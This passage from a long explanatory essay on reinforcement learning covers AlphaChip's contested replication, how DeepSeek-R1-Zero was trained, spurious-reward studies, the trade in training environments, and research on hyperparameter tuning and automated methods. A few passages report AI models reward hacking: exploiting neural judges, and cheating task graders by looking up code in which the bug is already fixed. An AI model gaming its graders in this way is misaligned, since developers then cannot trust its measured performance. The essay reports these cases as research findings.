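Across the three public designs and three manufacturing processes, annealing reached a lower proxy cost than pre-trained AlphaChip in six of nine cases. AlphaChip's three wins were all on the largest design. After the design software had finished, the annealing layouts had shorter wires in seven of the nine cases. The AlphaChip layouts had a smaller total signal delay in five cases according to the published figures, although the number in the paper's text is six. Human experts did better than AlphaChip overall on five of the six larger cases.

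The difference in computing time was much clearer. On one design, AlphaChip trained for 64 hours, annealing ran for about 11 hours, and Cadence's program took 20 minutes. Counting a GPU as ten ordinary processors, Cheng and colleagues estimate that AlphaChip used 21,507 processor-hours, annealing used 896, and Cadence's program used under 3.

They also found that one training run could learn normally while another with the same machine, settings and random seed failed. When a run on a large design failed, they tried up to two more. A user of AlphaChip would also have to watch for failed runs and restart them. Mirhoseini and colleagues had reported almost identical results from eight runs with different seeds, but those runs all used a single small design and a pre-trained network.

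### Why a failed replication is ambiguous

The successful rebuilds of AlphaGo Zero confirmed its method, but a failed rebuild is harder to interpret if tuning and pre-training are part of the method. The algorithm may be weak, or the testers may have skipped some of the work that makes it strong. Both explanations fit the poor result in the 2023 test, and Markov was too quick to conclude from it that the algorithm was weak.

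The second test makes missing labor a less likely explanation, because the testers had Google's pre-trained network and far more computation. On public designs, the evidence now favors the critics. AlphaChip does not reliably beat well-implemented simulated annealing, and it takes much more computation to run. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published outside reproduction of the *Nature* results.

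AlphaChip might do better in the hands of Google's engineers. Cheng's team used Google's default settings, apart from one weight that Google engineers had told them to change, and did not tune the system for each design. It put considerable work into its own annealing program, whose new version lowered proxy cost by up to 26%. The Google team had done the reverse in 2021, when it developed AlphaChip and compared it with a fairly basic form of annealing, and in both cases the method that the researchers had worked on hardest won.

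Expert tuning might still show that the algorithm is strong, but relying on it would weaken the claim that the algorithm produces layouts automatically. Nobody appears to have published a fairer test, which would give Google's engineers and annealing specialists the same public designs and the same number of working hours, and record every run.

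## Language models: DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the building of training tasks

Pre-training could determine whether AlphaChip learned to place a large block at all. It matters even more for language models, which are neural networks that generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A developer first trains the network to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, most of it written by people. This produces a base model, which can then be trained with RL. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, became famous because its developers applied RL to the base model without first training it on worked examples of good reasoning.

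### RL with checkable rewards

Many problems in mathematics and programming have answers that a program can check. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes several answers to the same problem and a program called a verifier scores each one, so nobody has to read them. Training then makes the tokens in the better answers more likely and those in the worse answers less likely.

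DeepSeek used an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). PPO, the algorithm behind OpenAI Five and AlphaChip, normally trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO does without one and compares each answer with the others in its group. If answer i receives reward r<sub>i</sub>, its advantage is

A<sub>i</sub> = (r<sub>i</sub> − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

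Suppose the problem is 17 × 24 and the model gives four answers: 408, 398, 418 and 384. Only the first is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.433. The first answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and the other three get −0.58 each. Training makes every token in the first answer more likely, including tokens in any steps that did not help.

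If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. Somebody therefore has to find problems that the model solves some of the time. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) studied this kind of training on a range of base models and reports that the training fails when the problems' difficulty does not suit the model.

### What DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned

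*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 steps. In each step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 problems, which comes to about 5.3 million answers over the whole run. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The average human competitor scored 37.8%.

The model's answers also grew much longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternatives. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. In one solution, which the researchers call an "aha moment", the model stopped partway through an equation and started again.

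The abstract credits these abilities to "pure reinforcement learning" and presents human-labeled reasoning as unnecessary. This accurately describes the RL stage, in which the model received only scores for its final answers and format. But the researchers overstate the case when they write that the growth in thinking time was "driven solely by intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications". They report in the same paper that they doubled the maximum length of an answer from 32,768 tokens to 65,536 at step 8,200, and that accuracy and length then jumped. Use of the word "wait" rose most sharply after step 8,000, so the longer limit may have contributed to that too. But the answers had been growing for thousands of steps before the change, and most of the growth probably needed no intervention.

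### What people supplied

| Input to R1-Zero | What people did | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | collected and filtered 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books | partly disclosed (kinds of text, not the full sources) |
| Problems | selected about 80,000 in mathematics, programming, science and logic | partly disclosed (details came months later) |
| Rewards | wrote rules for checking answers and format | disclosed |
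| Prompt template | instructed the model to reason first and then answer | disclosed |
| Answer length | doubled the limit during the run | disclosed |
| Earlier attempts | tried smaller models and other methods | partly disclosed (no count of runs or hours) |

According to the supplement to the *Nature* version of *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (September 2025), the base model had seen a "significant volume of reasoning trace data" because its training text contained so much mathematics and code. Some of the web pages in that text also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, though DeepSeek did not add these on purpose. R1-Zero's name recalls AlphaGo Zero, but unlike AlphaGo Zero, it did not start from random weights.

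The mathematics problems came from exams and competitions, and the programming problems from contests and from bug reports on the code-sharing site GitHub, so people who had never heard of the project did most of the work behind them. DeepSeek had to choose suitable problems and make sure a program could check the answers, which is why it left out mathematical proofs.

Outsiders knew little about this selection at first. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, an independent study from April 2025, describes the training data as coming "from unknown sources". The figures published later are not fully consistent. Training used 32 problems in each of 10,400 steps, or about 333,000 in total, which DeepSeek's paper describes as 1.6 passes through the data. That implies a collection of about 208,000 problems, not 80,000.

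The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning and the answer in their proper places. The team decided not to use a neural network to judge R1-Zero's reasoning, because it had seen models exploit such judges. In this kind of exploitation, called reward hacking, a model finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted.

R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For DeepSeek-R1, the version meant for the public, the team added a good deal of human and machine-made data:

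- Human annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a more conversational style. A language model then imitated the rewrites, and people checked the results.
- The team assembled about 800,000 sample answers for the model to imitate. About 600,000 of them contained reasoning that an earlier version of R1 had generated.
- It trained two further networks to score helpfulness and safety, and used them only in the last 400 steps of RL because longer use invited reward hacking.
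- It rewarded the model for staying in one language, which made it slightly worse at programming.

These additions did not improve every result. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, barely more than R1-Zero. It did much better in programming contests, beating 96.3% of human competitors compared with R1-Zero's 80.4%, but it scored lower on a test of graduate-level science, with 71.5% against 75.8%. The engaging first-person reasoning style of the released R1 also came largely from people. According to the *Nature* supplement, that style mainly reflects "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" and does not indicate humanlike intelligence.

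### Failed attempts and published costs

DeepSeek's first experiments used two smaller models, with 7 billion and 16 billion weights. As the models' answers grew longer, they became repetitive, and AIME scores did not improve. Only models with at least 32 billion weights made substantial progress. The team used the AIME as its main test for decisions like the choice of model size, so R1-Zero's AIME result probably overstates its ability a little, although the researchers do not specify which years' problems they used.

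The DeepSeek team also tried rewarding individual steps of reasoning, but found it hard to define a step, to judge whether it was correct, and to prevent reward hacking. They then tried a tree search like AlphaGo's, but a text has vastly more possible continuations than a Go position, and they could not train a network to evaluate unfinished answers well enough. The team cautions that these failures do not prove the methods cannot work.

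They put the cost of training at $294,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour:

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating data for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |

This total leaves out the base model, the experiments with smaller models, the failed methods and everyone's pay. The base model alone is a large omission, since *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) calculates that R1-Zero's RL used 3.75% as much computation as pre-training.

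### How much the base model could already do

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave DeepSeek's base model 500 mathematics problems before any RL. It already produced a fair amount of self-reflection, including phrases like "Aha!" and "Wait, I'm overthinking". R1-Zero, the model after RL, produced more such passages, but answers that contained them were not necessarily more accurate, so self-reflection was not clearly the source of the improvement.

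Liu and colleagues also found a possible cause of the long answers in standard GRPO, which divides each answer's contribution by its length. A wrong answer with an advantage of −0.58 receives a penalty of 0.0058 per token if it has 100 tokens, but only 0.00058 if it has 1,000. The model can therefore reduce the penalty per token by making wrong answers longer. When they removed this division, they got equally good results with shorter wrong answers.

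The prompt template strongly affected scores. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model that many researchers used to imitate R1-Zero, averaged 38.2% on five mathematics tests when given only the question, but 0.0% with DeepSeek's template. A team that began RL with the wrong template could therefore report a large improvement that was mostly a recovery of performance lost to the template.

### Training on random rewards

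In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how much information the reward needs to contain. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward and measured its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The model scored 49.4% before this training.

| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
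| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three-quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. With random rewards, models from two other families, Llama and OLMo, mostly stayed the same or got worse.

Shao and colleagues noticed that Qwen often wrote out its reasoning as computer code, although it could not run the code. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time and those without it 28.0%. During training with random rewards, the share of answers with code rose from 65% to over 90%. This seems to explain only part of the improvement. If the two accuracy rates had stayed the same, a share of 90% would have given

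0.9 × 60.9% + 0.1 × 28.0% = 57.6%

which is about 8 points above the starting score. Even a share of 100% would have added only 11.5 points, so the model must also have become more accurate within at least one type of answer.

In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, the part of GRPO that limits each update. They argue that clipping can strengthen whatever the model already tends to do, even when the rewards are random. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable verifiers, sets out two competing explanations. One is that Qwen had seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. The other is that random rewards help strong models of any family, and that clipping contributes too little to matter. The studies used different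 prompts, models and settings, and the review leaves the question open.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports training models with random rewards on strings of random tokens, with and without an instruction to solve a math problem. The outcomes differed sharply between the two conditions. Since neither the rewards nor the strings contained any mathematics, the difference had to come from behavior that the instruction brought out in the model.

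Two experiments suggest that R1-Zero's rewards did matter. Shao and colleagues tested Qwen on the 2025 AIME, whose problems were written after the model's training data ended. Correct rewards had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. DeepSeek ran a control experiment with an older Alibaba model, which could not have learned from the reasoning of OpenAI's first reasoning model because it was released earlier. RL raised its accuracy on the 2025 AIME to 18.1%, compared with 4.6% for the ordinary chat version.

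That older model had 7 billion weights, as many as one of DeepSeek's early failures, but Alibaba had built it for mathematics. So size alone does not decide whether RL works. Similarly, Liu and colleagues found that a small Llama model gained more from RL after they gave it extra pre-training on mathematics. Most plausibly, R1-Zero's rewards trained it to use its abilities far more reliably, and a large part of those abilities came from human writing.

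### The search for a stable recipe

DeepSeek published a training method that worked but did not report how much trial and error it took to find. Khatri and colleagues, most of them at Meta, give a better idea of how much such work can take. They call RL for language models "more art than science" and used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare ways of doing it. Their largest run took 100,000 GPU-hours, at most a quarter of the total.

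They described each run with a curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C<sub>mid</sub> / C)<sup>B</sup>)

Here R is the share of problems the model solves after C GPU-hours, R₀ is the share at the start and A is the ceiling it approaches. C<sub>mid</sub> is the number of GPU-hours at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B controls how steeply R rises. If R₀ is 0.21, A is 0.61 and B is 2, the model solves 41% of problems at C<sub>mid</sub> and 53% after twice as many GPU-hours.

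The curve helps because short tests can mislead. Some methods that looked better in small runs had lower ceilings, and some became unstable after about 4,000 GPU-hours. One important numerical problem was that the software for generating answers and the software for training the model calculated slightly different probabilities for the same token. Using more precise numbers in the last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. An outsider who copied the algorithm correctly but missed this detail could have concluded that the algorithm was weak, the same difficulty that arose with AlphaChip.

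The team then combined its best choices and removed them one at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours each. Most removals hardly changed the ceiling. The precision fix, which had helped a lot earlier, made little difference to the complete recipe at this model size, though it still helped a larger model. A curve fitted to the first half of the 100,000 GPU-hour run closely predicted the rest. Finding the recipe took much more work than following it, as was also true of OpenAI's Rerun.

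### The trade in training tasks

Training still requires problems, and the supply of exams and programming contests is limited. AI companies now also train models to use software and do office work, and people must build the environments for this training. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI around the beginning of 2026, interviewed 18 people who build or buy such environments. A typical environment is a copy of a spreadsheet program or a travel site. Each task has an instruction, such as to find the cheapest two-bedroom apartment for certain dates, and a grader that scores the result.

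Some companies build environments themselves, and others buy them from start-ups or from firms that used to sell labeled data. The interviewees gave these typical prices:

| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200–2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Simple copy of a website | about $20,000 |
| Detailed copy of a product like Slack | about $300,000 |
| Contract with a supplier | often six or seven figures per quarter |

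Mechanize, a start-up that sells environments, estimates that training a model on one task costs about $2,400 in computing. If so, writing an expensive task costs nearly as much as training on it. Mechanize has a commercial interest in this comparison because it makes good tasks seem like good value.

Total spending is much less certain. The Information reported in September 2025, in an article cited by Barber and Denain, that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's analysis, estimates that Anthropic was spending tens of millions a year on coding and computer-use environments. Both figures could be right, since the first is a plan and the second covers only part of the market. *Feeding the machine*, a news feature from late 2025, gives a rough industry estimate of over $10 billion a year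 for all training data made to order, nearly all of it spent by about five companies.

AI companies pay professionals to write rubrics for tasks whose results no program can check, such as writing an advertisement or a financial analysis. A rubric is a detailed list of what a good answer must contain, and another model can use it to grade answers. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports that the work attracts underemployed writers, new graduates with advanced degrees and people who have lost their jobs. Pay varies widely. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports advertised rates of $400 an hour for attorneys, and Dataconomy reports that Mechanize offered engineers salaries of up to $500,000.

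This work can be insecure even when it pays well. The Chinese report *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 凤凰网, 2026) follows a writer, given the pseudonym Katya, who had lost her content marketing work to AI. She joined Mercor, a company that sells training data, after seeing an advertisement for writing work starting at $45 an hour. An AI program interviewed her, and she had to install monitoring software on her computer. She then joined several hundred people writing questions, ideal answers and rubrics. Each task took several hours. The managers called the buyer only "the client". Mercor paused the project two days after she started and canceled it without warning a few days later.

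Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. Neither workers like Katya nor outsiders can tell which model the work helped to train. This labor is at best partly disclosed, because the public knows that the industry exists but not how much of its labor went into a given system.

Building training tasks is also ongoing work, unlike writing the rules of Go, which is done once. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that a model solves at least 2–3% of the time, and one suggested dropping a task once the model succeeds in about 70% of attempts. As a model improves, some of its tasks therefore become too easy and new ones are needed. The new tasks need repeated testing because models find ways to cheat the graders, for example by looking up a later version of the code where the bug is already fixed. Suppliers told Barber and Denain that experts were fairly easy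 to find, and that managing them and checking their work was the hard part.

### How far models build their own tasks

Models already do some of this work. DeepSeek had an earlier model write programs that generated test cases for R1's programming problems. The team then used people's correct contest submissions to throw out faulty tests, and incorrect submissions to find tests that caught real mistakes. Models also graded answers against reference solutions and ranked pairs of answers for helpfulness. In each case the models extended existing human work, such as contest submissions, reference answers or instructions on what to prefer.

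Building a whole environment was harder. One researcher complained to Barber and Denain that everyone was using AI to copy websites and that the copies were too buggy to be useful. Another worried that contractors were secretly using language models instead of their own judgment. These complaints are almost a year old, and coding models have improved a lot since then, so copying a website may no longer need many engineers. Nobody appears to have published the share of training tasks that models now create without human help. The advertisements for lawyers in October 2026 suggest that human judgment was still worth paying for, at least for work that no program can check.

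## How much tuning matters, and methods that automate it

Most of the teams described so far published settings that worked, so it is unclear how much worse other settings would have been. Researchers have measured this on smaller problems, where training thousands of programs is practical. The best-known experiments date from 2017 to 2023, and many use simulated robots, such as Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid, which earn rewards for moving forward. Some newer algorithms are less sensitive to their settings, but PPO, which most of these experiments use, is still a standard choice.

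### Random seeds

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained a simulated cheetah to run using TRPO, the algorithm that PPO was meant to improve on. They did ten training runs with the same hyperparameters but different random seeds. When they split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group, the results looked as if they came from two different algorithms (p = 0.0016). There are 126 ways to split ten runs like this, and some will look striking by chance, so the p-value deserves little weight. The experiment still shows that an average of five runs can be far from the true average. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep RL paper that Henderson's team reviewed, including their own, used five seeds or fewer.

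Some of those papers also reported only their best runs. Suppose that a method scores 100 in one run out of five and 50 in the others, so its true average is 60. If a team trains it five times, the chance that at least one run scores 100 is

1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup> = 67%

and the best score will average 50 + 0.67 × 50, or about 84. With ten runs it will average about 95. The method is the same in both cases, and only the number of attempts has changed. A rival team that honestly reports its average would need a method 24 points better just to draw level with the best of five.

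Henderson and colleagues also compared three published implementations of TRPO using the same hyperparameters. The implementations scored 1,939, 834 and 205 on the cheetah task. Settings that seem minor could matter even more. When the team gave PPO a larger policy network and changed nothing else, its score on Hopper fell from 2,790 to 61.

### Details in the code

PPO is best known for clipping, which limits the size of each update. The standard PPO code also contains nine smaller additions, such as rescaling the rewards and gradually lowering the learning rate, that the original paper barely describes or leaves out. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues tested how much these additions contribute by training PPO without them and TRPO with similar ones. Each score below is based on at least 80 trained agents.

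| Algorithm | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with additions | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO without additions | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |

On Hopper, the additions raise PPO's score by 371 points and TRPO's by 423. Switching from TRPO to PPO raises the score by only 99 points without the additions and 47 with them. Most of PPO's advantage over plain TRPO therefore came from details that a reader of the PPO paper would hardly have noticed. This work was partly disclosed, since anyone could read the code.

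Engstrom and colleagues go too far when they add that the choice between PPO and TRPO makes no significant difference. On Humanoid, TRPO with additions beats PPO by 224 points. Some of that gap may come from tuning, because they searched for the best combination of additions for TRPO but took PPO's from the existing code.

In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues studied more than 50 such choices by training over 250,000 programs on five simulated robots. The programs hardly learned when every choice was set at random, so the researchers started from a good configuration and varied a few related choices at a time. Shrinking the initial weights in the last layer of the policy network improved performance on Humanoid by 66%, although papers rarely mention how these weights were set. Putting the value estimates on a standard scale was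 crucial for two of the robots and harmful for a third. One of PPO's nine additions, a limit on how fast the value estimates can change, made results worse at every strength they tried, so people had evidently been copying it without checking whether it helped.

### Which settings need tuning

Eimer and colleagues varied up to 11 hyperparameters in each of three popular algorithms, including PPO. The worst value of a hyperparameter did about as well as the best in only 7 of 126 comparisons. One or two hyperparameters had most of the influence on each task, but these differed between tasks. For PPO, the learning rate mattered most on one simple control task and the clipping limit on another.

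*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, the newest large study, found a similar pattern. The learning rate was the most important setting for every algorithm across 54 Atari games. But across 57 control tasks the most important setting varied, even for a single algorithm, so tuning only the learning rate can miss the main problem. Several algorithms in the study learn from recorded data instead of by trial and error, so the results may not fully apply to programs like OpenAI Five.

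Covering many settings by hand takes a lot of work. Trying three values for each of seven hyperparameters means testing 3<sup>7</sup> = 2,187 combinations. Eimer and colleagues tried three automatic tuners, each with a budget of ten full training runs, and write that these matched or beat the best result from a systematic search of 125 runs. Their figures support this for the best tuner, DEHB, but not for all three. On a task called Acrobot, where lower scores are better, DEHB scored between 71 and 72 and the systematic search scored 81, while a tuner called PB2 scored 305 when it had to tune everything at once. On harder tasks, the best tuners equaled or beat a search by hand with less than a twelfth of its budget.

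An automatic tuner that tries many settings on the same few seeds may also pick settings that suit those seeds but do worse on others. Eimer and colleagues therefore recommend tuning on one set of seeds and reporting results on another.

### Population-based training

Bayesian optimization, which DeepMind used to tune AlphaGo's search, is slow when every test is a complete training run. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, presented a method that tunes while training is under way:

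1. It starts between 10 and 80 copies of a program, with different random weights and hyperparameters.
2. After each copy has trained for a few million steps, it compares their recent scores.
3. A copy in the bottom fifth discards its weights and hyperparameters and takes over those of a randomly chosen copy in the top fifth.
4. It multiplies each of the new hyperparameters by 0.8 or 1.2 and continues training.

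For example, a copy that takes over a learning rate of 0.0010 continues with 0.0008 or 0.0012. If the change helps, other copies adopt it later.

The team compared this method with random search, in which the same number of copies trained with fixed settings and exchanged nothing. Population-based training raised the average score from 93% to 106% of human performance on 15 levels of a 3D maze-like environment, from 147% to 181% on four Atari games, and from 36% to 39% on six small StarCraft II tasks. Scores for both methods are for the best copy in each population, so both benefit from selection.

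Random search is a weaker baseline than an expert. The closest comparison with human tuners was in machine translation, where the existing settings came from "a huge amount of hand tuning and Bayesian optimisation". Population-based training raised the translation score slightly, from 22.30 to 22.65, and found a learning rate schedule much like the one people had designed.

Part of the benefit comes from changing settings during a run. When Jaderberg's team used the final hyperparameters from the start, the programs did worse. OpenAI's engineers also changed settings partway through the Dota 2 run, but they had to decide when and by how much themselves.

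People still chose which hyperparameters the method could vary. They chose three for the maze-like levels, three for Atari, and only the learning rate for StarCraft II. They also set the starting ranges, the population size and the score that decided which copies survived. Populations of ten or fewer gave less reliable results, so this kind of automation requires many runs at once.

### The robot hand and the Rubik's cube

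In October 2019 OpenAI showed a robot hand solving a Rubik's cube. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained the hand's control program entirely in simulation, using PPO. No simulation matches reality exactly, so researchers often use domain randomization, which varies the simulation's physics during training so that the program learns to cope with differences. In an earlier project with a simple block, OpenAI's team had spent months manually adjusting the ranges of variation.

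Automatic domain randomization uses a program to adjust how much the simulation's properties vary. Training starts with one simulation based on measurements of the real robot. The program repeatedly picks one property, such as the size of the cube, sets it to the edge of its current range and tests the hand. It widens the range a little if the hand does well enough and narrows it if the hand does badly. By the end of training, simulated gravity ranged from 6 to 14 meters per second squared, around its real value of 9.8.

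A conventional program, the Kociemba solver, chose the moves to solve the puzzle, and the hand learned only to carry them out. The paper states this plainly in its task description but omits it from the abstract. The team also simplified the movements by having the hand turn only the top face, which was much easier to turn than any other. The hand flipped the cube to bring the right face to the top before each turn.

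The team tested each version ten times on one fixed sequence of 26 turns and 17 flips. For convenience, the hand started with a solved cube and scrambled it, which the team considers as difficult as solving a scrambled one.

| Training | Sensing of the cube's faces | Average steps completed | Half the sequence | Whole sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges set by hand, two weeks | sensors inside the cube | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
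| Automatic ranges, two weeks | sensors inside the cube | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, several months | sensors inside the cube | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| Same program | cameras only | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

The 20% in the third row is two successes in ten attempts. The first two rows are the only fair comparison between automatic and hand-set ranges, and both versions failed every time. The large improvement came with months of further training on a larger scale, while the team kept changing the simulation, the hyperparameters, the network and the randomization method itself. Whenever a new network design would have meant starting over, they trained the new network to imitate the old one, which served the same purpose as surgery in the Dota 2 project. Akkaya and colleagues disclose all this, but they don't provide a dated list of changes like the one for OpenAI Five.

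The evidence for automatic randomization is stronger on the simpler task of turning a block. After equal training, the version with automatic ranges averaged 13.3 consecutive turns, and the version with hand-set ranges averaged 2.7. OpenAI's older, carefully tuned program had averaged 18.8 when it was new, but only 4.0 when the team retested it after modifying the robot and its surroundings. Hand-tuned ranges could therefore work well, but the team would have had to retune them whenever the hardware changed.

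People chose the properties to vary, the thresholds for widening a range, and the rewards, which included a 20-point penalty for dropping the cube. They also set the maximum force of the hand's motors manually, because this protected the hand from damage better than their automated methods did.

### DreamerV3: one set of hyperparameters

Another way to reduce tuning is to design an algorithm that needs less of it. The algorithms in the Dreamer series learn a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action, and then practice largely on imagined sequences of events. The second version still needed tuning, and its paper, *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), recommends searching over three settings for each new task, with four, four and two possible values, or 32 combinations.

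The third version, DreamerV3, uses the same hyperparameters on every benchmark. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) lists them in a single table. The same settings are used for tasks with camera images or sensor readings, 2D or 3D worlds, and button presses or continuous movements. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, the version of the paper published in *Nature* in 2025, the algorithm outperformed specialized methods across more than 150 tasks. Without human examples, it also learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft, which takes a long series of steps.

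Tasks need different settings partly because their numbers have different sizes. DreamerV3 reduces these differences automatically. For example, it transforms sensor readings with the function

symlog(x) = sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1)

which turns 10 into 2.4 and 10,000 into 9.2. The second reading was a thousand times larger than the first and is now about four times larger. DreamerV3 also rescales rewards according to the range the program has been earning, so that one setting for exploration can serve a game that pays thousands of points and a task that pays a single point. That exploration setting was one of the three that users of the second version had to search for.

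Researchers developed these techniques over three generations of the algorithm, and the table of final values doesn't list the alternatives they tried. But a new user does not have to repeat that work. DreamerV3, like AlphaZero's shared search settings, is evidence that people can sometimes tune an algorithm once for many tasks.

### DiscoRL: a learning rule found by machine

All the methods described so far use learning rules that people wrote. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) trained a program to find its own rule on toy problems, and the rule worked reasonably well on Atari games. A larger version, DiscoRL, appeared in *Nature* in 2025. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) explain the method on the project's web page, *disco rl*.

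DiscoRL replaces the hand-written update rule with a second neural network, the meta-network. It takes an agent's recent predictions and rewards as input and outputs targets for the agent's actions and predictions. The agent then adjusts its weights to move closer to these targets. At first the meta-network is random and its targets are useless. The system trains many agents at once and calculates how a small change in the meta-network would have affected their scores.

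The calculation uses the chain rule from calculus. Suppose that raising one weight in the meta-network by a small amount raises one of an agent's weights by twice that amount, and that the agent's score rises five times as fast as its own weight. The score then rises 2 × 5 = 10 times as fast as the meta-network's weight, so the system increases that weight. It adds up these effects over all the weights and agents, and repeats the process until the meta-network is a good learning rule.

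People did not define what some of the agent's predictions should mean. Some of these turned out to anticipate large rewards or how uncertain the agent would soon be about its next action.

DeepMind trained the first rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games. It scored 13.86 on them, according to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), one reader's summary of the *Nature* paper. That score, an average of the middle half of the normalized scores, was higher than those of all earlier published rules. The comparison favors Disco57 because it was developed on the same games. Its results elsewhere are more convincing. It beat published methods on ProcGen, a set of games not used in its training, and would have placed third in a 2021 competition on the dungeon game NetHack. A second rule, Disco103, trained on a wider range of environments, did about as well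 on Atari and better on the other benchmarks.

Finding Disco57 took 64 hours on 1,024 TPU cores, and finding Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 cores. The search for Disco57 used about as much experience as three ordinary experiments on each Atari game, which is little compared with years of human research on learning rules. But like the totals for OpenAI Five and DeepSeek-R1, these figures exclude the work of developing the method, which had been under way since at least 2020.

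According to the 2026 summary, people still designed the agent's network, the form of the targets and the method for improving the meta-network. Language models can now search for better rules by editing the code directly, and *RLDiscover* (2026) reports improved versions of PPO and two other algorithms found this way.

### What people still chose

| Method | Search space | Training tasks | Objective | Computation |
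|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population-based training | one to three hyperparameters and their ranges | mazes, Atari, small StarCraft II tasks | recent game scores | up to 80 copies at once |
| Automatic domain randomization | properties of the simulation to vary | turning a block, moving a Rubik's cube | successes per attempt, with thresholds | for the cube, 64 GPUs and 920 other machines for months |
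| DreamerV3 | none for each task, since the settings are fixed | existing benchmarks | each task's own reward | length of training on each benchmark |
| DiscoRL | form of the agent and the meta-network | 57 Atari games, later a wider set | rewards of the agents | over 1,000 TPU cores for about three days |

In every row, people defined success and decided how much computing to pay for. The automatic methods also have their own settings, such as the factors 0.8 and 1.2 in population-based training. The automation still saves work, because people can often leave these settings alone while the program makes many smaller decisions they would otherwise have to make.

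### Tuning for each new task

The strongest evidence that new tasks need less tuning than before comes from DreamerV3 and DiscoRL, because both worked on very different tasks without adjustment. But DreamerV3's developers chose its settings and benchmarks, so tests by other people are especially useful. *Flying on Imagination* (2026) tested several sizes for the parts of a DreamerV3-style world model on simulated drones. In the study, the same configuration worked across environments, and the sizes affected the quality of the model's predictions far more than the environment did. This supports the claim that DreamerV3 is robust, although all the environments involved flying the same kind of drone.

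PPO can need retuning even for a closely related task. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), researchers found settings that worked for training a simulated car to park in perpendicular and diagonal spaces, but the same settings failed for parallel parking. To get similar results there, they had to change the learning rate, collect more experience for each update and train for longer.

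The need for tuning has therefore fallen most for people who can use a robust algorithm on a task similar to those its designers tested. RL for large language models is less settled, as Khatri and colleagues' search for a stable recipe showed. Even with good default settings, somebody has to specify what the program should achieve. The parking researchers rewrote the reward for parallel parking before they found that they also needed new hyperparameters.

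## AI agents as experimenters: rebuilding AlphaGo in 2026 and related trials

The tuner that DeepMind used on AlphaGo could only search within formulas that people had written. Coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs on their own, can rewrite the formulas. They can also read the results, suggest why an experiment failed and plan another, so they can take over parts of the research. AutoGo, a 2026 project that rebuilt AlphaGo with such agents, is an especially useful test of this ability because earlier rebuilds, such as ELF OpenGo and Minigo, had already shown what work is involved.

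### How AutoGo worked

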